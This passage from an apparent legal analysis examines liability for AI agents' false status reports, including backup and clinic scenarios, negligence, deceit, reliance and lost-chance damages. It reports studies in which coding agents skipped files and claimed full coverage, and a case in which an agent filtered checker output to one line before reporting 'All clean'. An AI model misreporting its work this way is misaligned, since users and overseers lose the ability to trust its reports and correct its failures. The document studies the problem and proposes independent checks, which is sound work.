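The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, which either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% to 96% depending on the model, and it was no lower for more capable models from the same company.

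| What the agent did | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed full coverage | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The false claim did not cause those misses, since agents that admitted skipping files missed even more. But it left readers with no reason to check the skipped files. If an agent had reported skipping 30 files, readers would have known that somebody still had to review them.

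The researchers gave the agents in this test deliberately demanding jobs, because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. In a November 2026 study, Yang and colleagues instead looked at ordinary work by developers who had agreed to share their sessions. They found false or unsupported claims in 37% of the 435 reports, and 57 reports contained three or more. Their sample came from public software projects, so the rate inside companies may be different.

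Both studies cover only coding and file review, and many of the models that Smyth and colleagues tested now have newer versions, so the studies don't establish that a backup agent misreports 37% of the time. But a claimant can prove that this kind of failure was foreseeable without proving a rate. It is fairly safe to infer from the studies that a backup agent could fail this way, because it runs commands and interprets their output much as a coding agent does. The inference is weaker for the clinic's agent, which mostly sends messages.

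Model developers have also documented the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour seen in coding work. A small IT firm may never read these reports, but because it sells backups for a living, a court could expect it to learn the known weaknesses of the tool it uses to run them.

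### The available precautions

Foreseeing a risk matters legally only if a company could reasonably have taken precautions against it. The simplest precaution is to prevent the model from writing the word "verified" and have ordinary software insert it only when the log contains a successful check.

When a model does write the report, Yang and colleagues recommend that it state, for each claim, what the agent checked, under what conditions, which record supports the claim and what remains unchecked. Their example is based on the add-on that hung after its agent had promised a normal start. An accurate report would have said that the add-on started with a simulated program in 19 milliseconds, and that nobody had yet tried it with the real one. The backup agent might similarly report "copy finished at 02:14, restore not tested".

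Logs can also be misleading. In another of their cases, an agent ran a code checker but filtered its output down to one line, which showed the number of files checked and that the tool had applied no fixes. The line was genuine, but it proved only that the checker had run. The agent reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error.

An independent check of the result avoids this weakness because it does not depend on the agent's account. For backups, a separate program could restore some of last night's files to a spare machine and compare them with the originals. This would catch honest mistakes, broken disks and false reports. The clinic could automate its comparison of the laboratory's list with the messages delivered.

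When a report describes work that no simple program can check, such as a security review, a second AI model can compare the report with the log. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a guide to common types of false claim. On 2,356 claims from real reports, it caught 87% of the ones human annotators had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. Its macro-F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives equal weight to good and bad claims, was 93.06%.

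A court may be more interested in the comparison system from that test. It used the same model and log but was told only to look for unfaithful claims in the report, and it still caught 60% of them. A deployer that ran no check would have to explain why it had not tried something this simple. FaithDetector missed about one in eight unfaithful claims, and Yang and colleagues recommend using it to assist human reviewers, not replace them.

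Companies can also try to make agents admit unfinished work. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that newer Claude models disclosed their shortcuts on impossible coding tasks whenever the test asked for a final report, but almost never did so unprompted. Asking for a report is clearly worthwhile, though agents in OverclaimBench often gave misleading answers when asked what they had covered. Training has not solved the problem either. OpenAI had earlier rewarded a model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, yet the GPT-5.6 models released afterwards misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

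A developer can use that history to show that it tried. But once a company knows that its training has not worked well enough, it has more reason to check the agent's reports by means outside the model. It should also not overcorrect. An agent that attaches "this may be incomplete" to every report avoids false claims, but its users will soon stop reading the warning.

### The cost of a restore check

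The IT firm might reply that few of its competitors test their backups this way. A similar argument failed in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs would have received a weather warning if they had carried working radios, but most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York wrote that an entire industry may have been too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

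Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand suggested a way to decide. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, the fair comparison is between its cost and the reduction in expected loss. Suppose an automatic restore check would cost the IT firm $1,000 a year for this customer and cut the yearly chance of the $400,000 loss from 5% to 1%.

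- Expected loss without the check: 5% × $400,000 = $20,000 a year
- Expected loss with the check: 1% × $400,000 = $4,000 a year
- Expected saving: $16,000 a year, for a cost of $1,000

On these figures, leaving out the check was careless, even if the figures are not exact. The check would break even if it lowered the yearly risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, or if a failed backup cost the wholesaler $25,000 instead of $400,000. That margin is useful in a trial because the two sides' experts are unlikely to agree on the probabilities.

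The formula also limits what the wholesaler can demand. If the firm already ran the automatic check, paying a technician to rebuild the whole system by hand every week might cost another $15,000 a year. Even if this removed all the remaining risk, it would save only $4,000, so the firm would not be careless for refusing.

Deleting the words "and verified" from the message would have been cheaper still, costing the firm almost nothing, and the wholesaler might then have kept making its own copy. A court is unlikely to count the profit lost by removing a misleading word as a cost of taking care, even if the firm argues that customers like the reassuring version.

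American juries seldom see the formula, and English judges don't usually do the multiplication, though they weigh similar things. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground struck a woman standing in the road. The House of Lords found no negligence, because players had hit balls that far only about six times in 30 years and the risk of injuring anyone was very small. Judges would hesitate to put a monetary value on the clinic patient's health, but they would not need a precise figure, because an automatic comparison of two lists costs so little and a missed result can be so serious.

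### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Developers can't be sure in advance what a court will require if it compares costs case by case. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) instead proposes a list of design features, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what people commit to when they plan and act together. Software makes no such commitments, but users often treat an agent as though it did. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer takes reasonable care if the system's design supplies substitutes for those commitments.

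The agent must describe any high-risk action and get the user's approval before taking it. When someone might rely on its recommendation for an important decision, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is. It must also periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goals. The company that controls the logging must keep records that nobody can alter without detection.

Despite its name, the standard depends on whether the developer built certain features, not on what a reasonable agent would have done. A judge can establish whether those features were built without a theory of how language models work. Yao connects the requirement about uncertainty to negligent misrepresentation. If a legal research tool presents invented cases as if it had retrieved them from a database, a lawyer doesn't see the signals that would prompt a check, so the developer may be liable. If the tool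 labelled the cases as unverified and the lawyer ignored the label, most of the fault would be the lawyer's.

The standard has a gap in the backup case. The approval requirement covers actions that are irreversible, expensive or harmful to others, and sending a nightly status message doesn't look like one. A false assurance is dangerous because it leads people to do nothing, so there may be no risky action for the user to approve. Showing uncertainty does not help much either. If no check had taken place, "Verified, 96% confidence" would be worse than the original message, because readers would take the number as a sign of a real check.

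Yao's logging rule would help the wholesaler more. The IT firm or the developer controls the records, and Yao would let a court hold missing or selective records against whichever company controlled them. But good records do not ensure honest reports, as the agents in OverclaimBench left complete logs that contradicted their own claims. Nothing in the four requirements clearly obliges a developer to compare a report with the log before sending it. The requirement to check the agent's goals comes closest, since Yao mentions verifying sources before the agent makes factual claims. An express rule that no agent may report a check without a record of it would deal with the backup case better than all four requirements combined.

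Yao concedes that nobody has tested the standard against court decisions and that users may learn to approve requests without reading them. Any list of features also carries the risk that a company will install them all and never find out whether they work. A court should treat the features as evidence of care but still ask how often the finished agent misreports.

### Draft principles from the American Law Institute

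The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, is drafting principles on civil liability for AI. The lead drafters are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who proposed the malfunction doctrine. In a May 2026 podcast, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, Geistfeld described an early section that would require anyone who distributes, provides or releases an AI model or system to exercise reasonable care. That would settle whether developers owe a duty of care, but not what they must do about false reports.

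At that point the reporters were still finishing the first set of materials for a group of about 60 advisers, including the top lawyers of leading AI companies. The institute's council and then its members must approve each part. Geistfeld expected the project to take about a decade but thought courts would start citing drafts much sooner.

The principles may never cover the wholesaler. According to the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project concentrates on bodily injury and property damage, though the institute will consider later whether to expand that scope. The clinic's patient falls within it, but the wholesaler does only if lost data counts as property damage.

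### When a known error rate becomes recklessness

The more a company knows about its agent's false reports, the closer it comes to deceit. Freshfields reports that, in the taskforce's view, a developer or user can be liable if they were reckless about whether a chatbot's statement was true, not only if they intended it to be false.

Recklessness here means making a statement without caring whether it is true, which is more than serious carelessness. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tram company told investors that it had the right to use steam power, but it needed official consent, which it did not get. The House of Lords held that the directors were not liable for deceit because they honestly believed what they had written, even if they had poor grounds for it.

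A known error rate does not automatically meet that test. Suppose the IT firm sends each of its 50 customers one "verified" message a day, and one in a thousand of these messages is false. The firm sends 18,250 messages a year, so its manager can be nearly certain that about 18 will be wrong. The manager can still honestly believe any particular message, just as a careful accountant believes each set of accounts while knowing that accountants make mistakes. The firm may be negligent if it could have caught the errors cheaply, but it has not committed fraud.

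If the firm's own tests show that 300 in every thousand messages are false, and the manager leaves the wording unchanged, it is much harder to believe that the manager cared whether they were true. In American law, § 526 of the Restatement treats a statement as fraudulent if the speaker knows that they lack the basis for it that they state or imply. A manager who knows that the agent often writes "verified" without a check lacks the basis that the word implies, even if most of the backups turn out to be fine.

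The manager cannot avoid liability for fraud by refusing to check. Lord Herschell said in *Derry v Peek* that a person who deliberately shuts their eyes to the facts is as fraudulent as one who knows that a statement is false. A manager who merely didn't think of running a test would normally be negligent rather than fraudulent.

Warning customers how often the message is wrong would make deceit much harder to prove, because a firm that does so can hardly intend them to trust the message completely. A model developer that publishes a report on false completion claims gets some of the same protection. The report is good evidence that the developer could foresee the problem, but poor evidence that it wanted to hide it. This would change if the developer's sales staff promised reliable status reports while its own tests showed otherwise.

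To prove deceit by a company, a claimant in England may have to show that one person there was dishonest. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining a human agent's innocent false statement with facts that only the agent's employer knew. So if an engineer knows the error rate and a marketing manager approves the word "verified" without knowing it, both might be innocent of deceit, even though the company as a whole has all the information. The result could be different if the engineer had emailed the error rate to the manager.

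If the wholesaler cannot prove deceit, it may still be able to prove gross negligence, which in California means a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. A firm that measured a high rate of false messages and then declined to spend $1,000 on a restore check would have trouble denying gross negligence. The finding matters mainly because some contracts lift their liability caps for gross negligence.

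## Judging whether reliance on the report was reasonable

Even if the IT firm was grossly careless, the wholesaler's misrepresentation claim fails unless the wholesaler believed the message "backup completed and verified" and a sensible business in its position could have believed it too. CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in its draft, expected such claims to depend on whether someone had assumed responsibility for the AI's statement and whether relying on it was reasonable in context. The tribunal in *Moffatt* dealt with reasonableness in a few sentences, finding that customers could not be expected to check one page of a website against another. Judges in defamation cases have said more about when people should doubt an AI, but those cases are about reputation and so apply here only by analogy.

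### Actual and reasonable reliance

Actual reliance depends on what the claimant did with the statement. In *JEB Fasteners v Marks Bloom* (1983), the buyers of a company had seen accounts that overstated its stock. They lost their claim against the accountants because they mainly wanted the services of the company's two directors and would have bought the company anyway. The wholesaler would have the same problem if its staff had sent the nightly messages to a folder that nobody opened. Its best evidence would be an email, sent at the time, that cancelled the weekly copy and gave the messages as the reason.

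How careful the claimant had to be depends partly on whether the speaker committed fraud or was merely negligent. Under the American Restatement, a buyer of land may rely on the seller's lie that there is no mortgage, even if the public register is across the street. But a buyer who has seen that a horse has only one eye can't rely on the seller's word that it is sound. Victims of negligence get less protection, because § 552A bars a claim by someone who was negligent in relying on the statement, though many states now reduce the damages instead. If the wholesaler could have found the truth in a log it never opened, that might not matter in a fraud claim but could seriously weaken a negligence claim.

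### What courts weigh

Judges have no fixed checklist, but they tend to consider the same things:

- how much the relying party knew about the subject
- how specific and confident the statement was
- what it would have cost to check
- how much was at stake
- whether the speaker had been wrong before
- what warnings came with the statement

Several factors counted against the claimant in *James McNaughton Paper Group v Hicks Anderson* (1991). Accountants had hurriedly prepared draft accounts for a struggling company, and one of them told a prospective buyer that it was more or less breaking even. The Court of Appeal rejected the buyer's claim, holding that the accountants owed it no duty of care. The buyer's chairman was an experienced businessman who knew the company was in trouble and could have consulted his own accountants. The accounts were only drafts, and the remark was very general.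 These facts bear on whether reliance was reasonable, which English judges often consider when deciding whether a duty exists.

*Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), which involved a false assurance, went the other way. A surveyor inspected a modest house for a mortgage lender and reported that it needed no essential repairs, having failed to notice that a chimney had lost its support. The buyer, Mrs Smith, received a copy of the report and did not pay for her own survey. Bricks from the chimney later fell through the roof. The lender's paperwork had warned her that the report might be inaccurate and advised her to take independent advice. She still won in the House of Lords, which noted that about 90% of buyers relied on such reports and that surveyors knew it. The judges left open whether someone buying a very expensive house or a commercial building could also rely on one. A buyer with more at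 stake, and more money to spend on checks, may have to be more careful.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known American ruling on AI warnings came from a Georgia court in May 2025. Two years earlier, Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* says he first pasted in extracts from the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. He then gave it a link to the document. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT warned him that it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. It produced a summary anyway, which falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation.

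Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact "without attempting to verify it" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, 2025). OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about mistakes, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* adds that he had the real complaint and worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

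Cason also found no proof that OpenAI had been negligent, and she counted its warnings as part of the care it had taken. Walters had conceded that he suffered no loss.

Almost every factor therefore favoured OpenAI, so *Walters* is weak authority for the idea that a general disclaimer is enough by itself. The warning that ChatGPT could not open the link was much more informative than the standard one, because it gave Riehl a reason to distrust that particular summary. Goldman, who thought the lawsuit was terrible, drew only limited lessons from it, but he noted that if OpenAI's disclaimers were enough to defeat a defamation claim, there would be no point in bringing this kind of case. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters had made a similar objection, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who prefaces each rumour with "I don't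 know if this is true or not".

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A year later, a German court gave much less weight to the argument that users can check for themselves. In a judgment of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026), the Munich Regional Court ruled on two summaries that Google's AI Overviews feature had placed above the search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a publisher's online shop, and that search produced an answer beginning "Yes". One summary went on to accuse the shop of luring customers into subscriptions and frequently changing its name. The AI had mixed in information about unrelated companies, and one article it linked to as a source did not mention the publisher.

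Google argued that the links showed users that the summary came from other people's websites. Users could follow the links, it said, and knew they had to because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that users might find the error but held that this does not normally excuse the person who made the statement. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. Under German law, a publisher can be liable to the person or company a headline is about if the headline is false when read alone, even if readers could have found the truth in the article inside. The overview was a complete answer and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to investigate. The court also observed that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

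Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. German courts had generally required search engines to act only after a complaint about an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the overview as Google's own statement and issued an interim injunction against most of the claims. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

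The two rulings conflict less than they appear to from the headlines. Riehl had used ChatGPT before and saw repeated warnings, while the Munich court found no warning in the overview itself. The German test also depends on how a sensible member of the public would understand the words, whereas Cason considered what one experienced user knew.

### Starbuck v. Google

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over its AI's false statements that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. Google cited *Walters* to argue that its warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on its AI. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July. She could not tell what the warnings had said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read the statements had seen them. In *Walters*, the parties had gathered evidence on all of this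 before the judge ruled. Adams also noted that Delaware does not require proof that a reader actually believed a defamatory statement.

Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he wanted the court to believe the AI's account of its own conduct even though he had argued that it regularly lied about him. Adams let the allegation stand because at that stage she had to accept anything that was possible. At trial Starbuck would need better evidence. Similarly, a company investigating a failed backup should check the storage rather than ask the agent what happened.

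### From reputation to reliance

In a defamation case, the reader's failure to check harms someone else. The Munich publisher could not follow the links for everyone who searched for it, so it would have been unfair to count their failure to check against the publisher. The wholesaler is both the reader and the victim, so its own failure to check can count against it. The Munich court's point that a chance to check does not excuse the speaker therefore helps the wholesaler less.

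A warning also weakens the claim of someone who relied on a statement more than the claim of someone whom it defamed. Walters never agreed to let ChatGPT make mistakes about him, but a customer who reads a warning and carries on has at least had the chance to take precautions. The customer may not have seen the warning, though, because a developer often shows it to the firm that buys the agent, while the agent sends its reports to that firm's customers. The wholesaler's lawyers should ask the same questions as Adams about what the warning said, where it appeared and who saw it.

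The Munich court's remark about usefulness applies almost unchanged to reliance, and it matters more for agents than for search summaries. A search engine still works without AI Overviews, but an agent whose every action needs checking may save no work. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who "babysits" most of an agent's actions and says this takes several times longer than doing the job without the agent. Developers warn customers that agents make mistakes, but they sell agents as a way to avoid such supervision.

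There is also evidence that people are poorly placed to supervise AI agents. Participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues rated severe failures as harder to notice, and rated failures they had experienced themselves as easier to notice. Both findings are about what users believed, so they don't show how many false reports people would catch. A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested something closer to this. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, and when an automated aid failed to flag a problem, students who had the aid were more likely to miss it than students who had only the gauges.

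A defendant could correctly answer that being common does not make carelessness reasonable, but *Smith* shows that judges may consider common behaviour when the speaker knew about it and benefited from it. The wholesaler's argument will be strongest if the IT firm promised in its sales material that the wholesaler would no longer have to worry about backups.

### A wholesaler, an engineer and a patient

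The wholesaler hired the IT firm because it lacked the expertise to run its own backups. The message was specific, it came from the people doing the work, and no earlier error had come to light. The lack of known errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody notices a failed backup until they need it, but a customer can't be expected to realize that.

It is possible to estimate whether cancelling the weekly copy was sensible. Suppose the wholesaler has a 20% chance each year of a disk failure that would cost it $400,000 without a working backup, and its own copy would prevent the whole loss. Let q be the chance that the IT firm's backups are not working. Keeping the copy, at $8,000 a year, is worthwhile only if

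q × 20% × $400,000 > $8,000

which means that q must be above 10%. A business whose paid specialist reports every night that the backup is complete and checked can reasonably think the chance is much lower.

The storage alert is different because it was a specific sign that the backups might have stopped. Without paying for its own copy again, the wholesaler could have called the IT firm and asked to see one file restored, at a cost of perhaps $100 in staff time. On the same assumptions, that call is worth making if q is above 0.125%. So the wholesaler was probably reasonable to cancel the copy and unreasonable to ignore the alert. The rules about comparative fault determine whether ignoring the alert defeats its claim or only reduces its damages.

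A software engineer would have more difficulty showing that reliance was reasonable. Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to fix the checkout page, reads "All tests pass", and releases the fix without looking further. The tests never ran, and the shop loses a day's sales. A court would probably find the reliance unreasonable because the engineer, like Riehl, has the knowledge and the means to catch the mistake. The engineer can rerun the tests in minutes and has probably seen an agent make a false claim before.

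The answer could be different if checking the whole report would mean redoing the work, as when an agent says it has reviewed 400 files and found no security flaws. It would be more reasonable to confirm from the log that the agent opened the files, and then examine a few of the riskiest ones. Even a careful engineer can be misled. Yang and colleagues, for example, found a case where a health check was genuine but was for the wrong version of a service. Someone who makes a sensible check and still misses the error has a good argument that their reliance was reasonable.

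The patient whom the clinic's agent failed to contact does not need to prove reliance in an ordinary negligence claim. But suppose the agent had written to the patient, "Your results are normal and you don't need to do anything." The patient has no medical training and cannot check a laboratory result without the clinic's help. The stakes are high, but that calls for more care only if the patient could do something. Believing the message would almost certainly be reasonable, at least until the patient got worse or a doctor said something different. If the clinic sued the developer, its reliance would be harder to defend as reasonable, because its staff could have compared two lists in a few minutes.

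### A general warning and a specific "verified"

Suppose the IT firm's nightly message had ended with "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." The firm would argue that the warning was true and that the wholesaler read it every night. But the same words would have appeared below every message, so they gave no reason to doubt one night's backup more than another's. The message also said "verified", which a reader could reasonably take to mean that the firm had already done the check the warning recommended.

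The subject of the warning also matters. The warning in *Walters*, as quoted by Bar and Bench, was that output might not accurately reflect "real people, places, or fact". Many people know that a chatbot can get a stranger's biography wrong, but they may still assume that software can reliably report whether it has just run a command. A warning about facts in general does little to correct that assumption.

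In a 1993 securities case about bonds for one of Donald Trump's casinos, an American federal appeals court held that warnings can protect a company's optimistic predictions if they are substantive and address the particular risks, but that a blanket warning about risk would ordinarily be inadequate. Courts generally do not let such warnings excuse false statements about past events, and an AI agent's claim to have "verified" something is a statement about a past event.

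None of this binds a court in a negligence case, but it suggests that a general warning should not outweigh a specific "verified" when the reader is a wholesaler or a patient. The warning should count for more against an engineer who has the log open and can rerun the tests. A report that reads "Copy finished, restore not tested" would defeat almost anyone's claim to have relied on a check, because the reader would know that nobody had tested the restore. Specific wording like this would protect a firm better than another disclaimer. Clauses that exclude liability are different because they can apply even when the reader's trust was reasonable.

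### When false reports become common knowledge

Publicity about false reports makes it easier to show that a developer should have taken precautions, but also easier to argue that the claimant should have been suspicious. CMS notes the draft view that defamation damages may be lower if a tool is well known to hallucinate, because fewer people will believe it. A court might similarly expect more caution from people who rely on agents' reports.

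But not everyone has this knowledge. A developer has its own test results and an engineer may have read about them, while a patient opening a message from a clinic may not know that an AI wrote it. A court should ask what someone in the claimant's position knew or ought to have known, rather than what researchers had published.

Agents may also become more accurate. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) leaves open whether courts will give disclaimers as much weight once people trust AI more and use it in everyday decisions. Fewer errors would make trust more reasonable, but they might also make the remaining errors harder to catch, if Mittal and colleagues' participants were right that people more easily notice a failure they have experienced before.

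If courts accepted the argument from common knowledge without limit, suppliers of the least reliable agents would have the best defence. OpenAI came close to this position in *Walters*. NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* reports the company's argument that users who had received its warnings could not reasonably believe that ChatGPT's answers were ever accurate factual statements. A supplier of backups could hardly say the same about its status reports and still expect customers to pay for them. Courts can avoid rewarding unreliability by giving weight to the reliance the supplier invited, while still expecting customers to make easy checks. By the end of 2026, a court could fairly expect a business with $400,000 at risk to ask occasionally to see a file restored, even if it had received no alert. Expecting that business to pay $8,000 a year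 for a second backup, in case the first supplier's reports were false, would be much harder to justify.

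## Proving that inaction caused the loss and dividing it

Even if the wholesaler reasonably believed "backup completed and verified", it must show that believing the message caused its loss. Courts usually apply the "but for" test, under which the claimant must show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's fault. For a false assurance, the claimant must prove that it would have acted on a true report and that acting would have prevented or reduced the harm. In *Kent v Griffiths*, where an ambulance arrived late, the patient could prove both because she would probably have gone by car and reached hospital in time.

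### What a true report would have changed

The result can depend on what the true report would have contained. If it had read "Backup failed", the wholesaler would probably have called the IT firm, which might have repaired the backups in time to save all the data. If it had read "Copy attempted, result not checked", the wholesaler might only have kept making its own weekly copy, which could have been several days old when the disk failed. The wholesaler will find it easier to prove that it would have kept making the weekly copy, because that depends on its own habits and not on how quickly the firm would have made repairs.

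English courts decide what a claimant would have done on an all-or-nothing basis. Lord Hoffmann explained the rule in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a House of Lords case about late cancer treatment. If the wholesaler would more likely than not have kept making the copy, the court treats that as certain. If not, this part of the claim fails. But when the outcome depends on what an independent third party would have done, the court can award damages for the lost chance. If losing the data deprived the wholesaler of a 40% chance of winning a supermarket's business, the wholesaler could recover 40% of what that business was worth. Lord Hoffmann admitted that the distinction looked arbitrary and said it rested on policy.

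Past behaviour is often the best evidence of what a claimant would have done. In *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol* (1962), a steel erector whose employers had not supplied a safety belt fell to his death from a tower. His widow lost because he had rarely, if ever, worn a belt and so would probably not have worn one that day. The wholesaler is in a better position because it had made a copy every week until the messages persuaded it to stop.

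The storage alert is more awkward for the wholesaler, which overlooked it even though it was a true warning. The IT firm will argue that the wholesaler would have overlooked a true report as well. The wholesaler can reply that it had stopped looking for trouble because the firm told it every night that there was none. Records of how the wholesaler handled alerts before the nightly messages began would help settle the point.

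The agent's log can show when the backups started failing, and so when a true report would have reached the wholesaler, but not what the wholesaler would have done next. Yao treats the log as the main evidence of where an agent's work departed from what the user had authorised. A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that, if the IT firm kept no log, a court could draw inferences against the firm or view the wholesaler's evidence more generously. The taskforce also expects experiments to help, so an expert might rerun the agent with a restore check switched on to see what it would have reported.

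The wholesaler must then show that the copy would have worked. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a hospital doctor failed to examine a night watchman who was vomiting after drinking tea that contained arsenic. The man died, and his widow lost her claim because he would have died even with proper treatment. If the wholesaler still has any of its old weekly copies, it should try to restore them before the trial, because the IT firm's expert certainly will.

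Hindsight distorts testimony about what someone would have done. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. A wholesaler that has just lost $400,000 may sincerely believe that it would have acted on the slightest doubt. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an American federal appeals court considered a similar problem with patients who say they would have refused an operation if they had known the risks. It asked what a reasonable patient would have decided, partly because it distrusted testimony given after the injury.

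Hindsight can also make the claimant look more careless than it was. An alert that the storage had stopped growing looks ominous to anyone who knows that the backups were failing, but it may have arrived among dozens of trivial ones. A court should look at the whole inbox for that week before deciding how careless the wholesaler was.

### Late treatment and lost chances

The clinic's patient may be able to prove that a true report would have led staff to telephone and that treatment would then have started on time. It is often much harder to prove that earlier treatment would have worked.

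Dr Scott told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless, but it was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. According to statistics from other patients, the delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Gregg was still alive when the House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two. He would probably not have survived ten years even with prompt treatment, so he could not prove that the delay had deprived him of ten-year survival, and the majority refused to compensate him for the reduced chance alone.

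Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought it irrational to compensate a patient who loses a 55% chance of recovery but not one who loses a 45% chance. He pointed out that English courts already award damages for other lost chances, such as a chance to win a lawsuit or a beauty competition. Lord Hoffmann answered that the course of a disease has a definite cause even when nobody can discover it, and that courts deal with such ignorance by making the claimant prove the case. He thought paying for possible causes would have enormous consequences for insurers and the National Health Service, so Parliament should decide whether to do it.

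Lord Hoffmann also relied on *Laferrière v Lawson* (1991), a Canadian case very close to the clinic example. A doctor failed to tell a woman that a biopsy had found breast cancer. She learned of it four years later and died three years after that. The Supreme Court of Canada refused compensation for her lost chance of a better outcome.

The Washington Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983). Leslie Herskovits had a persistent cough, and his healthcare provider gave him cough medicine without testing for cancer. He was diagnosed with lung cancer six months later and died in 1977. An expert estimated that the delay had reduced his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. The trial judge dismissed the case because he would probably have died anyway, but six of the nine justices allowed it to continue.

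Those six disagreed about the reason. Two would have let a jury decide whether the increased risk was a substantial factor in the death. The other four treated the lost chance itself as the injury, which the widow could prove had more likely than not occurred. Under their approach, if a doctor's mistake destroys a 40% chance of survival, the family receives 40% of the damages for the death. No opinion won five votes, as the Washington Supreme Court later acknowledged.

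Suppose the clinic's patient has died, and full damages for the death would be $1 million. An English court would award nothing for the death on either set of percentages, although it could still compensate for other harm that the delay had probably caused, such as an extra operation. A court that pays for lost chances could multiply the full damages by the drop in the chance of survival, as Massachusetts's highest court did in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008):

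- Gregg's percentages: (42% − 25%) × $1,000,000 = $170,000
- Herskovits's percentages: (39% − 25%) × $1,000,000 = $140,000

If prompt treatment would have given the patient a 70% chance and the delay cut it to 25%, an English court would probably award the full $1 million. Most American courts would do the same, including those that award only a share when the original chance was below half. Awarding full damages above half and a share below it is generous to claimants, because courts never discount the strongest cases for uncertainty.

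The English rule looks worse when the same agent makes the same mistake many times. If it misses the disease in 100 patients whose chances match Gregg's, about 17 people die who would otherwise have survived ten years. No family can show that its relative was one of the 17, so the clinic pays nothing for those deaths. Paying for lost chances comes closer to the real harm but is still too low. About 75 of the 100 patients die within ten years, and if each of their families receives $170,000, the clinic pays $12.75 million, while full damages for the 17 deaths would be $17 million.

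Justice Brachtenbach, who dissented in the Washington case, raised a good objection to relying on statistics alone. He imagined a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one, where an unidentified taxi hits a pedestrian. The taxi has a 75% chance of being blue, but making the blue company pay for every such accident would be unfair. He wanted evidence about the particular patient, and noted that the location of Herskovits's tumour made surgery harder than average. The clinic's patient should therefore present scans and laboratory results as well as survival tables.

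Some American states reject claims for lost chances altogether. In *Mohr v. Grantham* (2011), the Washington Supreme Court extended them to patients who survive. A stroke had left Linda Mohr permanently disabled, and she alleged that poor treatment had reduced her chance of avoiding the disability. In Germany, when a healthcare provider makes a gross error that could generally cause the patient's injury, section 630h of the Civil Code presumes that it did unless the provider proves otherwise.

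### When several failures combine

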